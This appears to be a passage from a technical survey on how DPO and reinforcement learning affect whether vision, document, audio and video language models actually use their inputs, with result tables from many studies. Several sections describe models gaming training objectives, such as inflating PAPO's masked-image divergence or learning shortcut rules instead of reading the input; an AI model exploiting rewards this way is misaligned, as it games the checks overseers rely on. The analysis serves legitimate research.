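An anchor treats the chosen response as good, but that response may only be less wrong than the rejected one, like the description with the nonexistent umbrella. DPO could lower the likelihood of both street descriptions, so that a third with neither mistake becomes more likely. An anchor works against this by making the umbrella description more likely, including its false claim. This problem is smaller for a dataset such as RLHF-V, where people have corrected the chosen responses.

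With off-policy responses, an anchor can also train the model to copy another writer's style, whether or not the answers fit the images. The benefit may also be small, because a response can nearly satisfy the anchor even if the model almost never writes it. OPA-DPO partly avoids this problem by first fine-tuning the model on corrected answers, so that the anchor protects responses the model is already more likely to write.

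No experiment appears to have compared training with and without an anchor while varying the accuracy or source of the chosen responses. Wang and colleagues leave developers to set $c$ according to the data, so they could use a lower value when they trust the chosen responses less. Developers could also anchor only the responses that someone has checked against the image, and train on the rest with the comparison terms alone.

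## Does preference training make a model rely on images more or less?

Preference training and reinforcement learning can make a VLM rely on images more or less. DPO has produced models that read images better than models trained on the same data with supervised tuning. But reinforcement learning on geometry problems made a small model worse at locating points in a plot, even as its benchmark score rose. The best-tested explanation for such differences is the training task: a model learns to use the image when it can't get the reward without it.

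### DPO against supervised tuning

The main evidence that preference training helps comes from a controlled comparison. Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, combined Qwen2.5 language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with SigLIP2 image encoders of 86 million to 1 billion. After ordinary training on 3.2 million examples, they trained two versions of each model on 20,000 preference pairs. One version received supervised tuning on the chosen responses, and the other received DPO, which also uses the rejected ones. Both methods updated every parameter, including the encoder's.

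With a 3-billion-parameter language model, DPO led by 3.3 points on questions about charts and text in images, 2.2 points on questions about visual detail, and only 0.1 points on questions that depend mostly on knowledge.

Song and colleagues then detached the encoder and projector from the language model and tested them alone. In one test, they trained a simple linear classifier on the image features to recognise the object categories in ImageNet, a standard photo collection. In the other, they used a small network to label what each patch of an image shows, to test whether the features preserve location. They repeated the comparison with GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers. Each cell gives the result after supervised tuning, then after DPO or GRPO.

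| Model and method | Average of 16 benchmarks | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Patch-label recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with SigLIP2-L, DPO | 59.4 → 61.0 | 48.5 → 50.5 | 30.2 → 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 62.8 → 65.9 | 52.0 → 53.9 | 33.7 → 35.5 |

The differences are small but consistent across encoders, and they carried over to another language model. When Song and colleagues froze a SigLIP2 encoder and trained a new model around it, the average score was 52.4 with the original encoder, 54.6 with one tuned with supervision in both stages, and 55.6 with one given DPO in the second stage.

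To see why, they mapped how strongly each loss pushes on different parts of the encoder's output. In one example, the question is whether there are curtains on the window. Both responses say yes, but one describes a floral pattern and the other describes white curtains. In such cases, DPO's gradients were concentrated on the region that mattered, while those from supervised tuning were scattered. So even if the visual gradients of two similar responses largely cancel, as argued earlier, the remainder can point to the right part of the image.

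However, the maps are illustrations rather than measurements. Each comes from about 20 training steps on a single example, and the two methods produced similar maps for general requests such as "Describe the photo in detail". The maps also show where the training signal goes, which is not the same as what the trained model uses.

NaturalBench gives better evidence that a model uses the image, because a model that ignores the photos gets a group accuracy of zero. The DPO-trained model with 1.5 billion language parameters scored 25.1%, compared with 16.5% after supervised tuning. The 0.5-billion version scored 17.8%, compared with 12.8%. Some of these gains could again come from a weaker tendency to answer "yes".

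### Better vision or less damage?

Song and colleagues don't report a run with the images removed from the preference pairs, so we don't know how much of DPO's advantage depended on the images. They also don't report benchmark scores for the model just before the second stage. DPO's lead could therefore mean that DPO improved the model, that supervised tuning damaged it, or both.

Several results suggest that supervised tuning damaged the model. DPO averaged 60.4 with only 3,000 pairs and 61.3 with 40,000, while supervised tuning rose from 56.4 to 59.5 over the same range. One explanation is that the model was already near 60 and DPO changed it little. When 80% of the second-stage data had a very different format, the supervised model's average fell from 62.2 to 53.2, while DPO's stayed stable. With the 1.5-billion-parameter language model, DPO also beat supervised tuning by 12.1 points on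 MMLU, a text-only test of academic knowledge. That is far more than its lead in any of the four groups of image benchmarks, so its advantage was not specific to vision.

Damage doesn't fully explain DPO's lead. ImageNet accuracy rose with the amount of DPO data but not with the amount of supervised data, which suggests that DPO improved the features. Song and colleagues also repeated the comparison with shorter responses that suit supervised tuning better. For the 3-billion-parameter model, DPO's lead almost vanished on charts and text but remained at least 2.2 points on visual detail.

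Adding more preference data eventually lowered scores. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DPO's average peaked at 61.4 with 60,000 pairs and fell to 54.7 with 150,000. Scores on charts and text fell from 64.0 to 50.1, while scores on knowledge questions fell only from 54.1 to 51.3. Song and colleagues kept the learning rate and other settings fixed, and suggest that adjusting them might reduce the decline.

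### Why a correct guess earns full reward

Most measurements of image use after training come from reinforcement learning with a reward on the final answer. In GRPO, each response $i$ in the group that the model writes for a question gets a reward $R_i$ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not. Training then raises or lowers its probability according to its advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

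Suppose the model writes five responses to a geometry problem and two are correct. One correct response reads an angle from the diagram. The other assumes the triangle is isosceles, because triangles in such problems often are. Both have an advantage of 1.22, and the three wrong responses have −0.82, so training reinforces the lucky assumption as strongly as reading the diagram.

If the assumption is right often enough that all five responses succeed, every reward equals the mean and the correctness reward provides no training signal, so it does not push the model to start checking the diagram. DPO's signal is similarly weak on a pair that the model already ranks correctly from the wording of the responses, but it does not disappear completely.

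Controlled studies cited in *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) found that post-training improves reasoning more readily than perception, and they attribute this to the weak link between the reward and perception. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 200 errors that Qwen2.5-VL-3B made after GRPO and found that 67% came from misreading the image, such as attaching a label to the wrong side of a triangle. This fits that explanation, but without the same count for the model before GRPO, it doesn't show that GRPO made perception worse.

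### When benchmark scores rise and grounding falls

Ye and colleagues found that training on gray canvases kept about half of the gain on geometry problems. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for longer, 400 steps on Geometry3K with the real diagrams, and this time updated the image encoder too. Accuracy on geometry problems rose from 17.5% to 43.6% in one run and 45.3% in the other.

They then gave the model plots of labelled points, named one of the points and asked for its coordinate. Each question came with two versions of the plot that had different answers, and the model had to get both right. It did so for 45.5% of pairs before training. Its score rose slightly in early training, then fell to 40.7% in one run and 41.3% in the other. Ye and colleagues call this decline "grounding corrosion".

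A decline of four or five points on one artificial task is modest, and it did not occur in every setting. In a shorter experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, training on real diagrams raised the score on the same plots by 3.5 points. Training on gray canvases raised it by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

The 3-billion-parameter model also got better at reading a marked point's value, but its ability to find a named point barely changed. When an arrow marked the point, so that the model only had to read its value, a 100-step run with real diagrams raised accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and one with gray canvases raised it by 13.8. When the model had to find a named point first, accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points with real diagrams and fell by 2.8 with gray canvases. A single score for image use would not show this difference.

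The errors in the gray-canvas runs were surprisingly consistent. Three separately trained models each failed 45 to 51 of the plot pairs that the original model had solved. On 39 of 40 individual plots where all three were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer. Models trained with real diagrams made many of the same mistakes. The training seems to have strengthened particular default answers, and the diagrams were not the cause.

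### More attention to the image

Measuring attention to visual tokens may not settle the question, but it provides some evidence. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examines three families of models that went through supervised tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning consistently increased the models' attention to visual tokens during reasoning, mainly in the middle and late layers.

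To test whether the models needed the images, they also counted the questions that each model answered correctly with the real image but incorrectly with a black one. This count did not rise consistently from the original model to the supervised one to the reinforcement-trained one, although average benchmark scores did. Greater attention to the image did not reliably mean that more answers depended on it.

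But the count underestimates visual skill in a model that has become better at guessing, and it can fall even if the model reads images better. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with the images, and 20 of those 80 with black images too. Its score is 60. If training raises these numbers to 85 and 30, its score drops to 55, because the count excludes questions the model also answers correctly with black images.

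Two experiments changed attention directly and got different results. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied VLMs trained to act in four simulated environments. The models became better at answering questions about what they saw. The encoder's features held about as much information as before, but that information became easier to recover from the language model's layers, which also attended more to the image. Adding a fixed bias towards visual tokens to the untrained model reproduced part of the improvement, so extra attention did contribute to better answers in this case.

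An experiment in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) rewarded attention to the image during training. This brought little or no improvement and harmed performance on some tasks. A model can receive such a reward for attending to visual tokens irrelevant to the question. *Reinforced Attention Learning* (2026) proposes the less direct approach of reinforcing attention patterns that lead to good answers.

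### Learning to reason from text

Reinforcement learning on text alone can improve scores on image questions, as it did for the Mistral models described earlier. In *MedVLThinker* (2025), text-only training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on medical image questions from 49.1% to 53.2%, more than training with medical images did. Adding image training afterward lowered performance. The image training questions were noisier than the text ones, which could explain these results even if the model has no problem learning from images.

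Such results are not evidence that the trained models ignore images. In *X-Reasoner* (2025), a VLM trained on text alone improved on image tasks, and it kept its advantage on the questions that models could not answer without the image. The model had learned a way of reasoning from text and could apply it to images.

In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), text-only training improved a Gemma model's answers to image questions that require a lot of reasoning, but hardly helped with simple factual ones. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with images modestly improved both perception and reasoning, but mainly improved perception if the model had first received strong supervised training in textual reasoning. This may be because, once a model reasons well, more of the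 reward it still misses is lost to mistakes in reading the image.

### Adding image dependence to the objective

Wang, Guo and colleagues try to make a model depend more on the image by changing the training objective. Their method is Perception-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO). For each response $y$, it compares the probability given the original image $m$ with the probability given a copy $m'$ in which a random 60% of the patches are masked:

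$$\rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid m',q)}.$$

A ratio near 1 means that masking made little difference to the response. PAPO adds a reward for the divergence between the model's output probabilities with the original and masked images, which it estimates as $\rho-\log\rho-1$. This is zero when $\rho=1$ and 0.31 when $\rho=2$. A weight $\gamma$ sets how much this term counts relative to the usual reward for correct answers.

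The estimate is also positive when $\rho$ is below 1. At $\rho=0.5$, for example, it is 0.19, even though the response is less likely with the full image than with the masked one. The term rewards a change in either direction, for wrong responses as well as right ones. Only the ordinary reward therefore favours correct readings of the image. As with the crops in mDPO, a model can also increase the term by learning to respond differently whenever it detects a mask.

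The table shows accuracy after GRPO with and without the PAPO term. Both versions used the same data and rewards. The vision-dependent group contains four tests that require the image, including one on counting.

| Model | General tests (%) | Vision-dependent tests (%) | Counting alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.9 → 53.4 | 43.0 → 45.6 | 55.8 → 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.5 → 63.5 | 54.1 → 59.4 | 73.9 → 89.8 |
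| Qwen3-VL-2B | 49.1 → 51.4 | 44.0 → 46.7 | 80.1 → 80.6 |

All three models improved more on the vision-dependent tests than on the general ones, as we would expect if they used the images more. But for the 7-billion-parameter model, the counting test accounts for most of that difference. Its average on the other three vision-dependent tests rose by only about 1.7 points. The researchers also sorted errors by hand and found 30.5% fewer perception errors with PAPO.

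PAPO's largest improvement in overall average, 17.5%, is over DAPO, a variant of GRPO. However, the 7-billion-parameter model's training collapsed in that DAPO run, and its average was 55.0%, below the 58.8% for ordinary GRPO. PAPO reached 63.2% in the same comparison, so part of the gain comes from more stable training.

PAPO can cause a collapse of its own because the divergence has no upper limit. A model can keep increasing it by making its outputs for the two images more different, without getting better at reading either image. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 49.9% at $\gamma=0.02$ but fell to 34.4% at $\gamma=0.04$, below the 47.9% it reached with GRPO alone. The 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at $\gamma=0.02$ and began writing words unrelated to the question. Collapse was more likely with fully black images than with partial masks.

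In the runs that collapsed, the model's choice of words became increasingly random for both the original and the masked image. Wang, Guo and colleagues therefore penalized this randomness for both images, which prevented the collapse at $\gamma=0.02$ but not at 0.04.

Another approach is to penalise a correct answer that stays the same when the input changes. Xu's *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) tested this by shuffling video frames. Without the penalty, the model kept 91% of its answers after shuffling. Penalties of 1 and 2 reduced this to 67% and 48%, but also reduced accuracy on the original videos from 82% to 61% and 55%.

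Xu interprets the lost accuracy as success that had depended on a shortcut. The reward could also explain the loss. With a penalty of 1, a correct, well-formatted answer earns 0 if the model gives the same answer after the frames are shuffled, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. If the order of the frames doesn't matter to a question, the model should still give the correct answer after shuffling, but this reward trains it to avoid that answer. Anyone using a method of this kind has to know that the changed input requires a different answer.

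### Reconciling the findings

The explanation with the most experimental support is that tasks differ in how much the text reveals about the answer. Ye and colleagues found that, without images, an untrained 3-billion-parameter model kept about 66% of its above-chance accuracy on multiple-choice questions from MathVerse, a mathematics benchmark, but only 27% on BLINK, which tests visual perception.

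They also tested this explanation directly in training, using the earlier task of finding the lowest point in a plot and similar tasks. Thirty steps of training with the plots improved a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 32.3 points on average. In other runs, they kept the plots, questions and rewards the same but added to each prompt a caption from which the model could work out the answer. The model earned nearly as much reward, but its accuracy without captions improved by only 12.0 points. Both sets of runs included the images, so the difference depended on whether the model needed them to answer.

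The mixture of tasks had a similar effect. Training on ordinary image questions alone did not improve the model's ability to find points. Replacing a third of those questions with the plots raised its score on that task by 27.5 points, and training on the plots alone raised it by 33.0. But the model trained only on plots fell from 50.9% to 41.9% on ordinary questions, while the one trained on the mixture stayed at about its original level. These results come from single runs with synthetic plots and GRPO, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment with DPO pairs. The explanation would also fit the reinforcement-tuned pathology models that gained almost nothing from the slides.

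A model can learn to use images more effectively without better visual features. In the plot experiments, the encoder and projector were frozen, so each plot produced the same visual tokens before and after training, but the language model still became much better at finding points. No experiment has tested whether preference training can improve the features while the language model uses them less.

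It is less clear whether training the encoder matters, because none of the comparisons below changes only whether it is trained. Song and colleagues updated the encoder and found better features, while Ye and colleagues updated it in the long runs where grounding declined. Those runs also used more steps and less carefully filtered data than the runs with a frozen encoder. Song and colleagues also found that a public RLHF model with a frozen encoder beat a supervised model by 3.2 points on charts and text, but the two models had different training data.

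The NaturalBench results of Wadhawan and colleagues partly test whether the choice of baseline matters. DPO raised all three models' scores above where they started, while supervised tuning lowered them. DPO's advantage was therefore partly a real improvement and partly due to the damage supervised tuning did.

Xie and colleagues have made the most direct measurement so far of how DPO affects reliance, by comparing their model before and after training. On their preference pairs, the trained model relied more on both the wording and the image.

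## Does the same neglect occur with documents, audio and video?

Models often neglect passages and sound, but there is little evidence so far that DPO causes this. Wang and colleagues suggested that DPO may ignore any part of a multi-part input, which is mathematically possible because nothing in the loss is specific to images. But most studies of passages and sound try to correct a model that already neglects the input. They don't delete the passage or sound from the preference pairs, as Wang and colleagues did with images.

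For any input $c$ and a version $c'$ without the relevant content, $M(c)-M(c')$ measures how much the preference between two responses depends on that content. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) calls this kind of difference the contextual preference gain. It applies the measure to multimodal models that invent objects, and concludes that existing preference methods are largely "context-blind". We would also need to know the gain before training to tell whether DPO caused a small gain.

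### When a model prefers its memory to the passage

Many systems retrieve documents and add them to the prompt so that a language model can answer from them. A retrieved passage may contradict something the model learned in pretraining. Suppose memory adds 4 to the log-odds of the remembered answer, and the passage adds 3 in favour of its own answer. The passage then lowers the probability of the remembered answer from 98% to 73%, so the model has used the passage, but its most likely answer is unchanged.

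Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *FIDES* that the conflict between memory and the passage is concentrated in a small fraction of the steps at which the model writes its answer. Researchers have also looked for attention heads, small components of the network, that favour either memory or the passage. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes findings that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, so adjusting one head is not a reliable fix.

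In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how often models follow a passage that contradicts their memory. They paired the same questions with true and false passages, and told the models to answer only from the passage. Llama-3.3-70B gave the passage's answer for 86.4% of the true passages but only 34.5% of the false ones. Among 39 models and modes, Qwen3.6-27B in thinking mode did best on the false passages, at 54.2%. It scored 89.6% on the true passages, where memory could also supply the answer.

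How a passage is written also affects whether models follow it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two earlier studies. In one, researchers replaced a name in the passage, and models kept the remembered answer 47% of the time. In the other, models followed fluently written false passages 96% of the time. When models often fail to follow a passage, clumsy editing may therefore be part of the reason.

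### Rewarding the passage's answer

*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used preference training to make models follow the passages they are given. Its training passages contain false facts, made by replacing some of the names in facts about well-known people and places. One passage describes the footballer Bobby Moore as American and Željko Komšić as president of the United States. The model has to name the head of state of the country where Moore is a citizen. The chosen response gives reasoning based on the passage and answers Komšić, while the rejected one uses the real facts and answers Charles III. Training uses the ordinary DPO loss, with the passage and question as the input.

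The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer before training, after supervised tuning on the chosen responses, and after Context-DPO. The measure for Natural Questions, a separate dataset with edited passages, is looser because it also counts responses that mention both answers.

| Model | One false fact (%) | Several false facts (%) | Natural Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 61.5 → 63.2 → 92.3 | 38.8 → 39.3 → 52.7 | 50.8 → 51.5 → 88.9 |
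| Llama3-8B | 35.8 → 36.9 → 69.7 | 21.7 → 23.5 → 48.9 | 60.7 → 61.8 → 98.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 → 39.4 → 78.6 | 14.1 → 13.8 → 46.7 | 54.5 → 56.2 → 94.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 → 24.8 → 74.3 | 10.0 → 11.5 → 54.9 | 54.8 → 55.7 → 92.5 |

The gains are large, and supervised tuning barely helped. Changing the prompt gave some models part of the gain. When Bi and colleagues combined an instruction to follow the passage with a prompt that presents the passage as someone's opinion, Qwen2-7B's score on single false facts rose from 24.0% to 58.0% without any training.

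These pairs also have a text-only cue, because the chosen answer is always the false one. A model that has memorized the facts could rank the pairs correctly without the passage by preferring the answer that contradicts its memory. This shortcut could also raise the test scores without making the model any better at using the passage. In the earlier example, if training removed memory's contribution of 4 and left the passage's contribution at 3, the model would give the passage's answer a probability of 95%.

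In their main experiments, Bi and colleagues didn't train models with the passage removed or swapped, but they did test the trained models without passages on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Changes in scores on its main multiple-choice measure ranged from a drop of 2.0 points to a gain of 0.6, so the models hadn't learned a general preference for falsehoods. But these questions differ from those in the training pairs, which cover facts about people and places. A stronger design would use each question twice, once with the false passage and once with the original, and reverse the preferred answer.

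### When ignoring the passage is right

Context-DPO rewards a model for repeating a false passage. That is reasonable if the user wants to know what a document contains, but harmful if the user wants the truth. *Task Matters* (2025) found that the same passage can help or harm depending on whether the task calls for the passage's content or for the truth. On tasks that need only the model's own knowledge, less plausible passages did less damage because models were more likely to ignore them.

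*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIST, a benchmark for this problem. It has 1,000 questions, each with no added context, a misleading hint, a correct hint, or related text that gives no answer. The hints include retrieved sentences, lecture notes and forum replies. Even strong models were vulnerable. GPT-5.5 got 96.0% of the questions right without a hint, but a misleading hint turned 10.5% of those correct answers into wrong ones.

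They then trained two smaller models with DPO. The chosen response was a correct solution, and the rejected one was a wrong answer the model had given after a misleading hint. One run used only prompts with misleading hints. Another, called SCOPE, used the same response pairs equally under all four conditions.

| Model and training | No hint (%) | Misleading hint (%) | Correct hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
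| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, misleading hints only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, all four conditions | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, misleading hints only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, all four conditions | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 |

After training only on misleading hints, Llama-3.2-3B scored 56.4% with a correct hint and about 70.9% with no hint. If it had learned to ignore hints, the two scores would be about the same. It seems instead to have learned to reject the hinted answer, which works on every pair in that training set. A correct hint still helped Qwen3-4B.

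The balanced pairs rule out this habit, because rejecting the hint gives the wrong answer when the hint is correct. They don't rule out ignoring hints, since the same response is preferred in all four conditions. But the trained models still used correct hints, which added 8.0 points for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 9.0 before training. Sun and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so small differences are uncertain, but the drop from 78.5% to 56.4% is too large to come from the choice of test questions.

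*RPO* (2025) also trains in both directions. The model answers questions with and without retrieved text. Some preference pairs teach it to use the text better, and others come from questions where the text turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

### Removing one fact from the passage

Another way to test whether a model uses a passage is to remove the fact that answers the question and see whether the model declines to answer. PFaithBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, pairs each question with one passage that contains the necessary fact and another that doesn't. Of the 39 models and modes, 35 answered when the fact was missing considerably more often than they refused when it was present. All of them sometimes gave the correct answer without the fact, presumably from memory.

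The same researchers found that training can teach a model to ignore whether a passage contains the fact needed to answer a question. They used GRPO, rewarding the model for answering when the passage contained the fact and for saying "I don't know" when it did not. The questions were either single-hop or multi-hop, which combine several facts. In two runs, one type of question always came with the fact and the other never did. In a third run, every question appeared both with a passage that contained the fact and with one that did not. The table shows errors by Llama-3.1-8B.

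| Training | Multi-hop: answered without the fact (%) | Multi-hop: refused with the fact (%) | Single-hop: answered without the fact (%) | Single-hop: refused with the fact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Fact present only for multi-hop | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Fact present only for single-hop | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
| Both passages for every question | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

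In the mismatched data, the type of question alone determined whether the model should answer. The model learned this rule so well that, in one run, it refused 95.6% of the multi-hop questions it had the facts to answer. With paired passages, the rule would be right only half the time, and the rates of refusing answerable questions and answering unanswerable ones both fell below 20%.

This is the best evidence that training on documents can produce the kind of neglect Wang and colleagues described, although it comes from GRPO. The model may still have used the passages, since multi-hop and single-hop passages also look different, but it relied too little on the relevant fact. The damage also varied between models. Qwen3-4B improved on multi-hop questions in both mismatched runs, but more with paired passages.

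### When the picture stands in for the sound

An audio-visual language model takes video, sound and text. The video often shows what the sound is likely to be, so the model can guess the sound without using the audio. For example, it may report a siren because the video shows a police car. Here the model relies on the video instead of the audio, whereas a VLM that ignores the image relies on the text.

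Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026) measured this neglect in *Don't Let the Video Speak* using AVHBench, a set of yes/no questions on which either the picture or the sound may mislead. As they gave their starting model more video frames, its score on questions about sound fell from 76.8 to 74.0. Adding sound raised its score on questions about the picture from 61.5 to 77.2. The model therefore used sound, but the picture sometimes overrode it.

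Their method, audio-contrastive preference optimization, trains on videos with swapped soundtracks. (They shorten the name to ACPO, but it's unrelated to Huang and colleagues' method for limiting the push on rejected responses.) Suppose clip $A$ shows a police car with its siren on, and clip $B$ has the sound of birds. Write $v$ for the video and $a$ for the audio. One kind of pair combines the video from $A$ with the sound from $B$ and asks what the model hears. The chosen response describes the birds, and the rejected one describes the visible car:

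$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(v_A,a_B,q,y_B^{\text{sound}})-\hat r(v_A,a_B,q,y_A^{\text{picture}})\big).$$

The other kind asks for a description of both the picture and the sound. It keeps the video and the response fixed and compares the original sound with the swapped one:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(v_A,a_A,q,y_A^{\text{both}})-\hat r(v_A,a_B,q,y_A^{\text{both}})\big).$$

This has the same form as mDPO's conditional term, with sound in place of the image, so the partition function doesn't cancel. The model also can't rely on the picture alone, because both sides show the same video.

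In the pairs with two responses, the chosen response always describes sounds and the rejected one always describes things seen, so a model could still pick the right one from the wording alone. But this cue is equally strong when the original sound is left in place, and training on those unswapped pairs gave the worst results of the three versions tested. The model evidently learned something from the swapped sound beyond the wording.

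Baid and colleagues made the pairs from 5,000 clips. These pairs made up 60% of the training examples, and the rest came from OmniDPO, an earlier method that compares clean inputs with noisy ones. With Video-LLaMA2, they trained only the projector that passes sound to the language model. The next table includes a second benchmark, CMM, and shows how often the model correctly said "no" when the picture suggested a sound that wasn't there. The captioning columns give CIDEr scores for descriptions of the sound.

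| Training | AVHBench sound questions (%) | CMM correct "no" (%) | Captions, original sound | Captions, swapped sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 64.5 | 27.9 | 13.1 |
| Supervised tuning | 76.2 | 71.5 | 31.3 | 16.9 |
| DPO | 76.0 | 72.0 | 27.6 | 16.5 |
| OmniDPO | 78.4 | 77.5 | 33.0 | 18.9 |
| Audio-contrastive | 79.9 | 82.0 | 43.6 | 30.6 |

Ordinary DPO improved both benchmark scores and the captions for swapped sound, so it did not make the neglect worse. The audio-contrastive method improved them more. Its accuracy on CMM questions whose answer was "yes" fell only from 82.0% to 80.5%, so the model hadn't just learned to answer "no".

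The captioning gains are harder to interpret. A language model wrote the short sound descriptions used in training, and another wrote the reference captions, so some of the improvement may come from a closer match in style. The score rose by 15.7 points on clips with their original sound and by 17.5 on clips with swapped sound. If the training had mainly stopped the picture from overriding the sound, we would expect a much larger gain on the swapped clips than on the originals.

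Training on clips with swapped sound did not help without the preference loss. Supervised tuning on their captions left accuracy on sound questions at 74.0% and lowered accuracy on picture questions from 77.2% to 64.3%. With the same preference pairs, the audio-contrastive method also improved two other models on AVHBench's sound questions, by 5.6 and 2.6 points.

### Replacing or silencing the recording

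Models that take only sound and text can also guess from the question without using the recording. *Mizar* (2026) introduces a small audio-language model and tests it by replacing each recording with silence or an unrelated recording. On MMAU, an audio benchmark, silence lowered its accuracy by 8.23 points and an unrelated recording lowered it by 9.24. An earlier model, Mellow, lost 5.80 points with silence and 6.51 with an unrelated recording. Both models used the sound, and Mizar gained more from it. These results don't involve preference training.

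*Escape the Language Prior* (2026) compares two forms of reinforcement learning, GRPO and MAPO. MAPO is meant to keep a model using the sound. One test used 200 MMAU questions that the untrained Qwen3-Omni had got wrong without sound. MAPO was 7.0 points more accurate than GRPO with the original recordings, but its accuracy fell by 11.0 points more than GRPO's when silence replaced them. This left MAPO about 4 points less accurate than GRPO with silence, so more than half of the extra drop reflects better answers with sound and the rest reflects worse answers without it. The comparison doesn't establish whether GRPO had weakened the model's use of sound, because both models had already been trained.

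Models can also report speech that isn't in a recording. *MECAT* (2025) tested several models on two clips without speech. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B reported a spoken sentence in one and the word "you" in the other, while Gemini-2.5-Pro correctly reported no speech in either. Two clips are only an illustration, but the invented speech must have come from learned patterns rather than the audio.

Some speech models receive written clues along with the recording. *Listen, Do Not Copy* (2026) accepts a clue only if the model can't get the answer from it when the recording is silent. Developers could run a similar check on audio preference pairs before training.

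With video, the result depends on what the control removes. Xu shuffled the frames, which removes only their order, so the model can still see every frame. Replacing the video with one that changes the correct answer would better test whether the model uses the video's content.

### Documents supplied as page images

Some systems turn long documents into page images because a VLM can process the images with fewer tokens than the text. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two forms using Qwen3-VL-8B. The model scored 55.60 on a long-document benchmark when given text and 35.10 when given images of the same text. On the reasoning questions, it scored 37.26 with text and 5.95 with images.

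When the researchers changed the font, spacing and colours but kept the words the same, the model's score for finding information in the document fell from 83.71 to 60.05. A model that answered only from the question or its memory would not have been affected by these changes, so the drop doesn't mean that the model ignored the pages. It seems mainly to have misread them, though some wrong answers may still have come from memory. Changing one fact on a page would help to separate reading errors from answers given from memory.

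Liang and colleagues then used DPO to bring the model's answers from page images closer to its answers from text. In each training pair, the input was the page images, the chosen response was the model's own answer from the text, and the rejected response was its answer from the images. The overall score rose from 35.10 to 53.77, which closed about 91% of the gap.

Better reading is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the trained model scored 44.17 on reasoning with page images, higher than the original model scored with the text. The training data covered the same kinds of task as the benchmark, so the model may also have learned how to approach those tasks. On a separate benchmark, LBench, the same training raised the score from 34.62 to 37.98, closing only about a fifth of the gap to the text score of 51.78.

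### Is a contrast in the input enough?

Changing only the input and keeping the response fixed removes text-only cues, but it can create a different imbalance. When Baid and colleagues trained a model only on pairs that compared two soundtracks, it answered questions about the picture less accurately than it had before this training, apparently because it had come to rely too much on sound. Adding pairs that compared two responses avoided the problem.

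| Input | What can replace it | Result of training on a contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Remembered facts or the type of question | Paired passages reduced both kinds of error, but the correct response changed too |
| Sound with video | The picture | Sound comparisons alone reduced accuracy on the picture, but adding response pairs avoided this |
| Page image | Possibly memory, though poor reading explains much of the error | DPO compared two answers to the same pages, so this did not test an input contrast |

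The method in *Context Blindness in DPO* compares preference margins instead of single rewards. It trains the model to prefer the correct response more strongly with the full input than with a degraded one. Both responses in a margin are scored with the same input, so the partition function cancels. But the method also rewards the model for preferring the correct response with the degraded input. If that input lacks the decisive content, the model can identify the correct response only from the wording or its prior knowledge, so this part of the loss may strengthen the preference that the comparison is meant to limit.
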